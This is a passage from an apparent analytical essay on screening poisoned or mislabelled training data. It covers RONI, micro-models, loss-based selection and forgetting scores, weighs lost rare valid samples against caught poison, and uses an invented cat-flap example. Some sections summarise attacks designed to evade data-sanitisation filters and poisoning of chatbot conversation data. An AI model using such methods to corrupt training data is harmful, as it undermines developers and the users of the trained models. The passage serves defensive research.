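An attack that appears in every slice can still be caught. In another test, the researchers put 20 variants of an attack into each of the 100 slices and a further 100 variants into the traffic for screening. A program had disguised each variant differently. All 100 micro-models flagged all of the new variants, because the ones in their training data looked too different for the models to learn anything useful from them. The cat-flap company can't count on the same result, since small, rough-coated terriers look much alike.

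The remedy that worked was for each server to also build a model of the traffic its own screen had rejected and exchange it with the other servers. The researchers contaminated one server at a time with each of four attacks and left the other two clean. Contamination cut the average detection rate to between 45% and 52%, and using the other servers' models brought it back to 100%.

There were two ways to correct the local model. One was to delete anything that another server classified as abnormal. This took less than half a minute, but it raised the false alarm rate to between 1.9 and 2.6 times its previous level, because traffic that is unusual on one server can be routine on another. The other was to recheck each packet in the training data, which took between 11 and 33 minutes and caused no such increase.

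The experiment assumed that the attacker hadn't reached the other two servers and that their operators were honest. Cretu and colleagues point out that a malicious partner could abuse the exchange. Still, the experiment suggests that reference models from different sources are more useful than ones that differ only in date. For the cat-flap company, this could mean using a model trained by a firm in another country, whose annotators don't include the neighbour.

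### Measuring damage instead of disagreement

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) introduced Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), the retraining test that IBM's inventors criticise, to protect SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its users' email. RONI measures only the damage to the model, regardless of whether a label looks plausible.

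To test one new email, the researchers drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the email they already had. They trained the spam filter on the 20 messages, trained it again with the new email included, and counted how many validation messages each version classified correctly. They repeated this five times and averaged the change in the count. They kept the training sets tiny because one email among 21 can change a model noticeably, whereas one among 10,000 would have little effect.

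RONI was tested against two attacks that make a spam filter block legitimate email. A dictionary attack causes the filter to block legitimate email in general, until the user gives up on it. In one version, attack emails making up 1% of the training data caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. A focused attack aims to block one specific email that the victim hasn't received yet, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

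RONI flagged every dictionary-attack email and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. Any threshold between those numbers would have separated the two groups.

RONI failed against the focused attack, whose emails looked no different from ordinary spam. RONI can only detect damage to messages in the validation set, and the targeted email hadn't arrived yet.

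Nelson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and 120 messages is a small sample. Even if RONI wrongly rejected 2.5% of ordinary spam, it would have about a 5% chance of rejecting none of the 120 messages.

In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) ran a larger test in which RONI did wrongly reject 2.8% of legitimate emails and 3.1% of ordinary spam. They used 100 training messages and 100 validation messages at a time. To set the threshold, they measured how much the spam filter's accuracy changed when they added messages from the email they already had. They rejected a new email only if its effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median.

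Losing those messages did little harm. The spam filter's accuracy on legitimate email fell from 97% to 95%, while its accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%. The researchers think that training on some legitimate emails makes the filter worse overall.

RONI again caught every dictionary-attack email. Against the focused attack, it caught 7% of the attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the words in the email he wanted to block, and 25% when he knew all of them.

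| Share of the target email's words the attacker knew | Target classified correctly without RONI | Target classified correctly with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

So RONI rescued about a fifth of the targets from the best-informed attacker, and the other four-fifths ended up as "spam" or "unsure".

In the earlier batch of 10,000 labels, 100 of them bad, a filter with these rates would discard about 300 valid samples. It would catch all 100 bad ones in a dictionary attack, so one in four rejected samples would be bad. It would catch only 7 to 25 in a focused attack, so at most one in 13 rejected samples would be bad.

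### Correct labels on harmful data

In both of these attacks on SpamBayes, the attack emails were spam and the training data correctly labeled them as spam, so a filter that looks for wrong labels would find no errors in them. It might still reject some of the emails by luck, if its reference models mistook them for legitimate ones, but neither team tested this.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, studied this kind of poison more systematically. Their attacker can add or alter samples, but someone else decides the labels. The attacker wants the model to get one chosen item wrong and everything else right. They tested the attack on four systems: an image classifier, a detector of malicious Android apps, a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, and one that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach.

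The attack on the app detector succeeded half the time. It needed 77 poisoned apps on average, or about 0.1% of the training data, and the detector kept 99% of its previous performance.

Android apps also show that poisoned samples can have correct labels. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products on a file. The researchers submitted 11,847 altered versions of apps that VirusTotal had labeled harmless, and it still labeled 89% of them harmless. These labels were correct as far as anyone could tell, because the apps did no harm to a phone and were harmful only as training data. IBM's horizontal probe, which collects labels for a suspicious sample from several other annotators, would presumably have confirmed most of these labels too.

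Suciu and colleagues tried three defences, which were RONI, micro-models and a new version of RONI called target-aware RONI. The new version has a large advantage because the defender already knows which item the model got wrong. It trains several small models that classify this item correctly, adds one suspicious sample to the training data of each, and counts how many now get the item wrong. If too many do, it rejects the sample. It then repeats the process with increasingly strict limits.

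The main figure in the table is the share of successful attacks that the defence undid. The figure in brackets is the model's performance after the defence, as a share of its performance before the attack.

| System | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | RONI | Target-aware RONI | Micro-models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 70% | Too slow to run | Too slow to run | No dates available |
| Malicious apps | 50% | 0% (98%) | 15% (98%) | Rejected all the training data |
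| Software flaws | 6% | 0% (97%) | 40% (67%) | 0% (33%) |
| Data breaches | 34% | Timed out | 20% (96%) | 55% (91%) |

RONI undid none of the attacks in the two systems where it produced a result. Even target-aware RONI undid fewer than half. Both check one sample at a time, but the attack works only when many samples act together. If it takes 77 samples to change one prediction, removing any one of them makes very little difference. Target-aware RONI did best on software flaws, where the average attack used only seven samples.

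Target-aware RONI can't screen new labels because it needs to know the attack's target, but it could help investigate an attack afterwards. If a cat flap lets in the neighbour's terrier, the company knows which prediction to examine and can look for the training samples responsible.

The micro-models had the best result in the table and the two worst. They worked reasonably well for data breaches, where the data consists of measurements over time and divides naturally into slices. For apps, they rejected the entire training set. For software flaws, they correctly identified the poison but also flagged a large share of the flaws that criminals had exploited, which were already rare (268 of 4,140). The model lost two-thirds of its performance and got none of the targets right. The targets were themselves exploited flaws, so losing most of its examples of exploited flaws presumably made the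 model even more likely to get them wrong.

The two experiments on micro-models are the most relevant to the IBM design, because both use votes by models trained on data from different dates. Their results don't agree very well. Cretu and colleagues raised one detector's detection rate from 0% to 100%, while Suciu and colleagues' results ranged from a useful defence to a destroyed dataset. The attacks in the network traffic were never designed to get past micro-models, whereas Suciu and colleagues' attack had to be inconspicuous. A server's traffic is also probably more repetitive than a list of software flaws. I doubt a company could know in advance which result it would get.

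These figures are for an attacker who knows everything about the system. When the attacker didn't know all the features the app detector used, the success rate fell from 50% to at most 12%. On images, hiding part of each picture from the attacker made little difference.

### Poison fitted to a known filter

Suciu and colleagues' attacker tries to make the poison look ordinary in general. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) goes further by designing poison to evade specific filters. Its attacker also knows the training data, the training procedure and the test set. The attack is availability poisoning, meaning that it aims to raise the overall error rate rather than cause an error on one chosen item.

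The experiments used five filters, each of which scores how abnormal each sample looks and discards the most abnormal 5% of each category. Two of them measure a sample's distance from the centre of its category, one in all directions and the other only along the line between the two categories' centres. A third measures the distance to the nearest other samples. A fourth looks for samples that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data. The fifth, the loss filter, trains a model on all the data and discards the samples whose labels fit that model's predictions worst.

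The researchers ran each filter separately and judged an attack by the filter that defended best against it. They added poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The filters discarded 5%, so they could have removed all the poison.

| Data | Error on clean data | Error after poisoning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 3% | 24% |
| Film reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
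| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

The first two rows show the best results from three attacks, and the other two show results from only one of those attacks. For the spam emails, adding about 124 poisoned samples to 4,137 genuine ones multiplied the error rate by eight.

The same filters stopped every attack from earlier research that Koh and colleagues tried, but those attacks weren't designed with these filters in mind. A company that tests its filter only against such attacks could wrongly conclude that it is safe. IBM's scoring formula is public, although an outsider wouldn't know the company's threshold or have its stored models.

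Digit classifiers held up much better than text classifiers, as Steinhardt and colleagues had predicted from their calculations. The researchers suggest that the number of features and the distance between the categories may explain the difference. Photographs of cats and dogs are more like the images in the dog and fish dataset than the digits, but in that experiment each image was represented by 2,048 numbers from a neural network, and the attacker could set those numbers freely, whereas someone who has to submit a real photograph has fewer options.

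The loss filter is the closest of the five to IBM's method because it also compares labels with a model's predictions. It helped a little, lowering the error on spam emails by a few percentage points. But its model had already trained on the poisoned samples, and a model can learn to fit a group of similar poisoned samples. IBM's stored models predate the new samples, so poisoned samples should be less likely to get past them. The experiment therefore shows that comparing labels with a model's predictions gives little protection once the model has trained on the attacker's samples, but it doesn't show that IBM's filter would fail.

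Two of the filters, one based on nearest neighbours and the other on the main patterns in the data, did not make the attack any less effective. Running several filters helps only if it is hard for the attacker to satisfy all of them at once, and in this case the attacker was able to.

### What each kind of score misses

Screening labels by their effect on accuracy, as RONI does, fails in different cases from screening them by disagreement with a reference model. To check a terrier labelled "cat", RONI would retrain the model with the terrier included and test it on the validation photographs. If none of these shows a terrier, the accuracy may not change, and RONI accepts the label. A clean reference model that recognises terriers would classify the photograph as a dog, which conflicts with the label even if no test set contains a terrier.

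For correctly labelled poison that does widespread damage, RONI has the advantage.

| Type of poison | Damage score | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, widespread damage | Should catch it | Should catch it while a clean model remains |
| Wrong label, one target | Misses it unless the test set contains something similar | Should catch it if a clean model recognises the item |
| Correct label, widespread damage | RONI caught every dictionary-attack email | Has no wrong label to find |
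| Correct label, one target | RONI caught 7% to 25% of focused-attack emails and undid none of Suciu and colleagues' attacks | Micro-models undid 55% of attacks on one system and none on another |

The entries with numbers and the entry on dictionary attacks come from experiments. The rest follow from how the scores work. The table also treats micro-models as a disagreement score, but this is a loose fit because they vote on whether a sample looks abnormal or suspicious, rather than on how confidently they would have labelled it differently.

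Neither kind of score reliably detects poisoned examples that are correctly labelled and aimed at a single target. The neighbour could use this attack only if he could submit his own pictures for other people to label.

Disagreement scores and RONI also differ in how much computation they need. A disagreement score needs one prediction from each stored model. Barreno and colleagues found that RONI made training about a hundred times slower, although they hadn't tried to optimize it. Suciu and colleagues couldn't run RONI on their image classifier because they would have had to train more than 50,000 neural networks for each limit they wanted to try.

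Both kinds of score can also penalize correctly labeled examples of something new. Barreno and colleagues warn that when a user correctly labels a new type of spam, RONI may reject it for being unlike earlier spam and more like legitimate email. They couldn't say how often this would happen. A Sphynx correctly labeled as a cat could fail for the same reason, if learning that hairless animals can be cats makes a small model misclassify a few short-haired dogs.

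A company could use both scores, perhaps by running the disagreement check on every label and RONI, which takes more compute, on only a few. If it runs RONI only on labels that the reference models contradict, it never tests the correctly labelled poison that RONI is better at catching. Testing a random sample of the accepted labels would avoid this, and might be enough against a dictionary attack, where every attack email does visible damage.

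### When the attacker reaches the reference data

Every method so far needs something that the attacker hasn't touched, which for a damage score is the validation set. Suppose the cat-flap company's trusted set has 50 photographs, including four terriers, and the neighbour has got three of those terriers labelled as cats. A new sample that teaches the model to call terriers cats now gains three answers marked correct and loses one. Measured accuracy rises by four percentage points, so RONI accepts the poison. It would also reject a correctly labelled terrier that undid the damage.

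Suciu and colleagues ran RONI without a clean validation set because they thought it unrealistic to assume that a defender has one. RONI undid none of the attacks, but the lack of a clean validation set may not be the reason, since each poisoned sample also did almost no harm on its own.

The best evidence of how poisoning affects disagreement scores is the first column of results for Anagram. The unscreened version trained on traffic that contained attacks, and it then detected none of the attacks of the same kind in the test. According to Cretu and colleagues, making it more sensitive would only have raised more false alarms, because the model had learned to treat those attacks as normal. A contaminated reference model in the IBM design would likewise accept mislabelled terriers as normal and fail to flag them.

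Koh and colleagues compared an attacker who accounted for how the poison would shift the filter with one who fitted the poison to the filter as it was on clean data. The adaptive attacker did only slightly better with 3% poison. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the adaptive attacker raised the error on the handwritten digits by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the other. A few bad samples can hardly shift a filter based on the average position of thousands, but they could more easily change a classifier's predictions for one breed, which may depend on a few dozen pictures.

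### Filters for conversations

Most of these experiments are old and use small models, but the problem persists with larger ones. In Furukawa and Oprea's study of crowdsourced conversations, existing filters missed most of the poison. One test set in that study had 100 poisoned examples among 5,140. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poison that survived 11 defences applied to the training data.

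These results apply to the IBM design only by analogy. A conversation has no short list of possible labels, so a reference model can't simply predict "dog" where the annotator wrote "cat". A developer could instead measure how likely each stored model finds the reply. That would flag nonsense, but a fluent, sensible reply would get a low risk score even if somebody wrote it to change the trained model's behaviour elsewhere.

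Only about 2% of the examples in that test were poisoned, so even a filter that wrongly flags few clean examples can also end up flagging mostly clean ones. If a filter caught 40 of the 100 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 5% of the 5,040 clean ones, it would flag 292 in total. A reviewer would have to read about seven flagged conversations to find one that was poisoned, and would need to recognise it. The other 60 poisoned examples would go straight into the training data.

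## What is lost when valid but unusual data is rejected

A stricter filter would stop more poisoned labels, but it would also discard more correct ones. Most of those correct labels would be on items that the reference models haven't learned yet, because their predictions rarely differ from correct labels on familiar items such as tabby cats.

### How one rejection leads to the next

If none of the stored models has trained on hairless cats, the correct label on a photo of a Sphynx will look like poisoned data when checked against them. Rejecting that example leaves the same gap in the next model's training data.

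In this invented example, each round brings 10,000 new labels, 50 of which correctly label a Sphynx as "cat". The screen uses only the newest model and rejects every Sphynx that this model mistakes for a dog. The first model mistakes 90% of the Sphynxes for dogs.

| Round | Sphynxes accepted (of 50) | Sphynxes in the ground truth | Next model's error on Sphynxes | Error if the company had accepted all of them |
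|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 88% | 60% |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 86% | 40% |
| 3 | 7 | 18 | 84% | 30% |

After three rounds, annotators have supplied 150 correct labels and the screen has rejected 132. The other 18 don't help much, because they are for Sphynxes that the model already recognised as cats. The patent's window of older versions would slow progress further, since labels that pass under later models could still be rejected because of the first one.

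The company might not notice. If Sphynxes are 0.5% of the animals at its customers' doors, an error rate on the breed of 84% instead of 30% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. If the company also draws its test set from accepted samples, nearly all the Sphynxes in it will be ones that some model classified correctly, so accuracy on the breed will look excellent.

Researchers have observed this loop in classifiers that choose training samples as they learn, keeping those whose labels fit their predictions. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024), both selection rules studied discarded samples from rare categories, and the imbalance grew during training. Selection became more accurate for common categories and less accurate for rare ones.

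A feedback loop can increase a model's bias even while its accuracy rises. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports both increasing together in a model that labels part of its own future training data. Users can also make the loop worse by leaving. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) gives the example of a speech recogniser that ends up receiving data only from native speakers, which may skew it further towards them. Similarly, a Sphynx owner who returns the cat flap stops supplying data on that cat.

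### What rare samples are worth

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that many odd pictures are useful for predicting other data, and that a learner can't tell which ones are. Losing even a few could therefore matter.

"Does Learning Require Memorization?" (Feldman, 2020) treats each category as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare. In a dataset of *n* samples, many subpopulations appear only once. A model often can't infer the label of such a sample from the other data, so it has to memorise it. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/*n* of all cases, similar cases will probably turn up later, and the memorised label will help with them. If it is far rarer, memorising the label gains almost nothing. A learner can't tell from a single sample which is true, so it has to memorise the useless labels to get the useful ones.

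Feldman calculates the added error from not fitting rare samples when the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, a standard long-tailed pattern. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that fails to fit these samples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. The best possible rate is about 15% if there are ten equally common categories.

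Feldman's argument also covers labels that may be wrong. Memorising a one-off sample still helps if its given label is more likely to be correct than any other, though it helps less when another label is almost as likely. Memorising a mislabelled Labrador doesn't have the same benefit, because hundreds of other Labradors show what the label should be. His theory therefore supports rejecting surprising labels on common animals and keeping them on rare ones.

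The theory assumes that a model can't predict a rare subpopulation well until it has trained on an example from it. That may be too pessimistic for a Sphynx, which has a cat's ears and whiskers. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes later proofs in the same line of work and says it is unclear how far they apply to more typical datasets.

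Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on real images. They trained thousands of classifiers, each on a random 70% of a dataset, so every image had some classifiers that had trained on it and others that hadn't. An image's memorisation score is the share of classifiers trained on it that predict its label, minus the share of the other classifiers that do. A high score means that models trained without the image usually predict something else. IBM's filter would flag the same image as risky if those models were confident in their predictions.

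About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The gap is small, but the memorised images included outliers and wrong labels, so the valid ones probably contributed more to accuracy than the average for the group.

The effect was much more concentrated in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs covered 888 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image.

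| Training data | Accuracy on all test images | Accuracy on the 888 |
|---|---|---|
| All training images | 76.1% | 72.1% |
| Without the influential images | 73.5% | 45.4% |

The researchers removed at most 2% of the training images, and almost all of the lost accuracy came from the 888 test images. They picked the training images for their effect on this test set, so a filter that discarded 2% of the data would normally reduce accuracy less. The strongest pairs of training and test images were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but over 80% of the pairs were weaker than these.

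Rejecting a label only when many models contradict it still discards valid data. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used 50,000 ImageNet images that people had since relabelled, and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. A single classifier contradicted the labels of about a quarter of the images, but only 28% of those labels were wrong. All 66 classifiers in the main group contradicted the labels of 1,892 images, and 61% of the labels with a clear verdict were wrong. By these figures, almost two out of five labels rejected by a 66-model consensus filter would be valid. The filter would discard only about 1.6% of valid labels, but it would catch only a fifth of the wrong ones.

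### Groups that lose more than others

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports one test of Co-teaching, a method that trains on the samples whose labels best fit its current predictions, on skin images with 20% of labels wrong. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the most common condition. For two rarer conditions, it discarded every correctly labelled image early in training, and its accuracy on both was zero. The correct labels for these two conditions fitted the model's predictions worse than most of the wrong labels in the dataset did, so no single threshold could have separated correct labels from wrong ones.

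One remedy is to choose samples within each category, as *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) does, so that rare categories don't compete with common ones. This would help with a rare skin condition, which has its own label, but not with Sphynxes labeled only as "cat", because the company doesn't know which of its cats are Sphynxes unless someone records the breed.

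Filtering can also harm a group that has no label of its own. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a filter meant to protect privacy by removing samples that a model would memorise. On coloured digits, the filter removed more of the images whose colour was less usual for their category, and accuracy on those images fell further. The paper calls this bias "in some sense definitional", because models memorise unusual samples more and the filter is meant to prevent memorisation.

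In *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) studied five datasets of records about people. They checked whether common error detectors flag records more often for people of a particular sex, race or age, and whether automated cleaning changes how fair the resulting predictions are. They concluded that cleaning can make predictions less fair, though not that it usually does, so a company should compare results for each group before and after cleaning.

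Training on every sample with a method that tolerates wrong labels can also affect groups unequally. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested this approach with a minority group making up 30% of the data. The model's probabilities stayed reliable for the majority until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but became less reliable for the minority even at low error rates.

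### When both labels are reasonable

Sometimes two annotators disagree and both are correct. If an image shows a cat and a dog, one may label the cat and the other the dog. Of Guo's images, 30% had a correct label but showed several objects that could have been labelled.

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) calls it a fallacy to assume that tasks involving interpretation have a single correct answer. It proposes collecting labels from many people and using the spread of answers to measure which interpretations are reasonable. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) develops this approach and argues that majority votes hide ambiguity. If seven out of ten annotators say "dog" and three say "cat", a company following this advice would store 70% dog and 30% cat instead of deleting the three "cat" labels.

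The argument is stronger for preferences between two answers from a language model. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 comparisons from each of two datasets in which annotators had disagreed. It traced many of the disagreements to how long an answer should be, how to format it, or personal taste. Annotators also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better. If a filter rejects the less common preference, a model trained on the remaining data will learn that everyone wants the same kind of answer.

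The objection to keeping minority labels is that an attacker can pass himself off as a dissenter, as the neighbour can by labelling a terrier "cat". If a picture has ten labels, his three accounts can move the stored label to 30% cat, whereas they would not change the result of a majority vote. If a picture has only one label, as in most of the cat-flap company's data, there is no disagreement to record, and accepting dissent means accepting his label.

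The company can ask a vet whether an animal is a cat or a dog, but no expert can settle whether a short answer is better than a long one. An attacker who keeps voting for answers that praise his own product therefore looks like a person with a preference. This makes dissent hardest to check in the tasks where it is most informative. The company could look for accounts that always dissent in the same direction, but this would also flag people with consistent tastes, and an attacker could avoid detection by voting normally most of the time.

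### Comparing two models' losses

Several methods are designed to separate unusual samples from wrong ones. One uses the loss, which is -log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model assigns to the supplied label. The loss is near zero for an expected label and high for a surprising one.

In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) try to find the samples that would most reduce the error on held-out data. For each candidate, they take the loss of the model in training and subtract the loss of a second model trained only on the held-out data. They then train on the samples with the largest difference. They use Bayes' rule to show that this difference approximates the reduction in error, so they don't have to train on each candidate first to estimate it.

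Here is an invented example with three pictures, all labelled "cat".

| Picture | Probability of "cat": current / held-out model | Loss: current / held-out model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0 |
| Labrador (wrong label) | 0.02 / 0.04 | 3.91 / 3.22 | 0.69 |
| Sphynx | 0.10 / 0.60 | 2.30 / 0.51 | 1.79 |

The current model has already learned the tabby. Both models give the Labrador's label a low probability, which suggests that the label is wrong. Only the current model gives the Sphynx's label a low probability, so it can still learn from that image, and the method picks it first. IBM's maximum rule would reject the Sphynx because the current model gives "dog" a 90% chance.

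This works only because the held-out data in the example includes some Sphynxes. Without them, the held-out model might also give "cat" a probability of 0.10. The difference would then be zero, and the method would rank the mislabelled Labrador higher.

Mindermann and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random. Their method reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for choosing samples at random and 28% for choosing those with the highest loss, which were mostly mislabelled. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) also reports that favouring high-loss samples works badly on noisy data. On a million clothing photographs from the web, Mindermann and colleagues' method reached 69% accuracy after two passes through the data instead of 30. The held-out model there had trained on a tenth of the data and was only 62% accurate, so the method doesn't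 need a very good one.

The results for rare categories were less encouraging. The researchers kept all the images from 20 categories of CIFAR-100 and only 6% of the images from the other 80. Their method chose somewhat fewer images from the rare categories than random selection would have, because those categories were also rare in the held-out data. They warn that the same could happen to minority groups, and suggest that a held-out set without such biases might correct this. For the cat-flap company, that would be a trusted set that contains enough Sphynxes and that the neighbour can't add to.

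### What a model learns late and forgets early

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, track the order in which a model forgets its training samples. They split the data randomly into two halves and train a model on the first until it fits every label, including the wrong ones. They then continue training on only the second half and record when the model stops predicting the supplied label for each first-half sample.

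The model learns both a Labrador mislabelled "cat" and a Sphynx correctly labelled "cat" late, so learning order alone can't separate them. When training moves to the second half of the data, the model soon forgets the Labrador's label because that half contains many Labradors labelled "dog". It retains the Sphynx's label longer because little in the second half contradicts it.

The table shows how well each measure ranked mislabelled samples above correct ones when 10% of labels were wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

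| Dataset | Time to learn | Time to forget | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The number of passes in which the model was right, a steadier measure of learning, scored about 0.90 on both CIFAR datasets, close to the scores for forgetting. But these scores don't show which valid samples a filter would lose. When Maini and colleagues removed the samples the model had learned last, accuracy fell more than when they removed random ones. With noisy labels, removing the samples the model forgot first improved accuracy.

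One experiment used 20 categories, each with five subgroups of 32 to 500 images. Learning time depended strongly on subgroup size but forgetting time hardly did, so a filter based on forgetting should be fairer to small groups.

The wrong labels in these tests were random, unlike the neighbour's. As with cross-validation, the labels on his terriers would make one another look correct, since about half of them would be in the second half of the data. A Sphynx wrongly labelled "dog" could also go undetected, since there would be few other Sphynxes to show that the label is wrong. The model has to train on a suspicious label before it can forget it, so the method suits a periodic clean-up better than a check on each new label.

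### Limiting the share of valid labels lost

A company can also choose its false rejection rate directly. For a rate of 5%, it scores verified samples that the models haven't trained on and sets the threshold so that 5% of them score higher. The filter will then reject about 5% of new valid samples, if they resemble the verified ones.

*GraphCleaner* (2023) derives a bound on the share of valid samples that it wrongly flags. *Knockoffs-SPR* (2023) controls the share of wrong labels among those it accepts, which protects the model from noise but doesn't limit how many valid samples are rejected. Filtering can still perform well on average. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) reduced label noise in an image dataset with real human disagreement from 4.6% to below 0.9% and kept most of the clean data.

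A low average rejection rate can, however, hide a high rate for a small group. If a batch has 10,000 valid labels, a 5% limit on false rejections allows 500 of them. Those 500 could include 45 of the 50 Sphynx labels, or 90%, while the filter rejects only 4.6% of the other valid labels.

A separate threshold for Sphynxes needs few verified pictures. Suppose the company scores 19 of them. A new Sphynx picture from the same source has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so a threshold at the highest of the 19 scores rejects about 5% of new Sphynx pictures on average. But somebody has to identify the Sphynxes first, and the neighbour benefits if the system mistakes his terrier for a Sphynx and applies the more lenient threshold.

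### Alternatives to throwing the sample away

Pickler and colleagues list two alternatives to deleting a suspicious sample. The company can correct the label, or keep the picture and ignore the label.

Automatic correction is the worst choice for a picture of a Sphynx cat, because it adds the picture to the ground truth as a dog, whereas rejection only leaves it out. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) finds that correction methods have a substantial chance of failing on rare items, because they have so few labels to work from. Keeping the picture but ignoring its label can have a similar result, since methods that learn from unlabelled pictures often train on the model's own guess.

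Down-weighting keeps the annotator's label but makes it count for less in training. If the company had given each of the 132 rejected Sphynxes a weight of 0.2, they would have counted as about 26 full samples, more than the 18 it accepted. The neighbour's terriers would get the same lower weight, but he could make up for it by submitting five times as many. A cap on the total weight of each account's suspicious labels would limit this, though he could get around it by opening more accounts.

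Holding a sample instead of discarding it avoids a permanent mistake, and storage costs very little. But a person needs to review some of the held samples. If the system only rechecks them against newer models, the cycle of rejection continues, because those models weren't trained on any of them either.

A reviewer can save time by grouping similar pictures. In the first round, the 45 rejected Sphynxes would form an obvious group, probably from many different households, whereas 20 terriers from one account would look odd. If a vet checked five of the 45 at random and found that they were all cats, the company could accept the whole group. This works well if the group is all good or all bad, but not if a few bad pictures are mixed in. If a tenth of the pictures were mislabelled, a random five would all be fine about 60% of the time.

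If those 45 were accepted, the company would have all 50 Sphynxes from the first round. Under the invented figures, the next model's error on the breed would be 60% instead of 88%, and the screen would accept 20 of the next 50 without the vet's help.

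## Evidence from real annotators and systems in use

Real crowd workers make far more mistakes than the 1% in the earlier batch of 10,000 labels. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses two sets of real answers. In one, 176 workers decided whether two descriptions referred to the same product and were right about 79% of the time on average. In the other, 85 workers judged whether tweets about companies were positive or negative and were right about 80% of the time.

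*Calpric* (Qiu, Lie and Austin, 2023) found a similar rate in a small test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. Workers read passages from the privacy policies of Android apps and chose what each passage allowed the company to do with personal data. About 78% of single answers were correct. When workers had to find the relevant sentences in the whole document, only 55% of answers were correct.

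Higher pay also raised agreement between workers, from 32% at less than $1 an hour to 76% at $5.20 and 77% at $13. A company with many bad labels might therefore gain more from asking a clearer question or paying a decent wage than from using a stricter filter.

If a false acceptance is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the earlier formula rejects every label that contradicts the model once 10% of labels are bad. Even at 20%, rejecting them all may be wrong, because the formula assumes that mistakes are unrelated to what is in the picture. Real mistakes are concentrated on difficult items, which are probably also the ones that the models get wrong.

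### Judging the user as well as the message

Those workers were not necessarily malicious, but members of the public who talk to a chatbot sometimes are. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how to train on the public's messages in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. In a sample of conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta, crowd workers rated 31% of the human messages as poor. They considered 42% of those, or about 13% of all human messages, rude or inappropriate. The other poor messages were mostly off-topic, nonsensical or incorrect.

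The researchers also built a test in which they knew which labels were wrong. Each run had 200 messages labelled "safe" or "unsafe" by about 20 simulated users, half of them trolls. One filter checked each message separately, using cross-validation much as Brodley and Friedl did, and removed it if the model predicted the other label. A second removed all messages from any user whose labels differed too often from the model's predictions. A third removed the worst users first, then any remaining messages whose labels differed from the predictions.

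The table gives the final classifier's error rate, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally.

| Behaviour of the trolls | No filter | Messages removed | Users removed | Both | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls present | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Flip 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Often label at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Label everything "safe" | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
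| Send only disguised unsafe messages, labelled "safe" | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Taking the user into account helped a lot in most cases. Against trolls who flipped 80% of their labels, the combined filter caught 83% of the bad messages, compared with 68% for the filter that checked only messages. The combined filter's precision was slightly lower, at 54% instead of 57%. Removing whole users worked less well because it also discarded the correct labels these trolls supplied.

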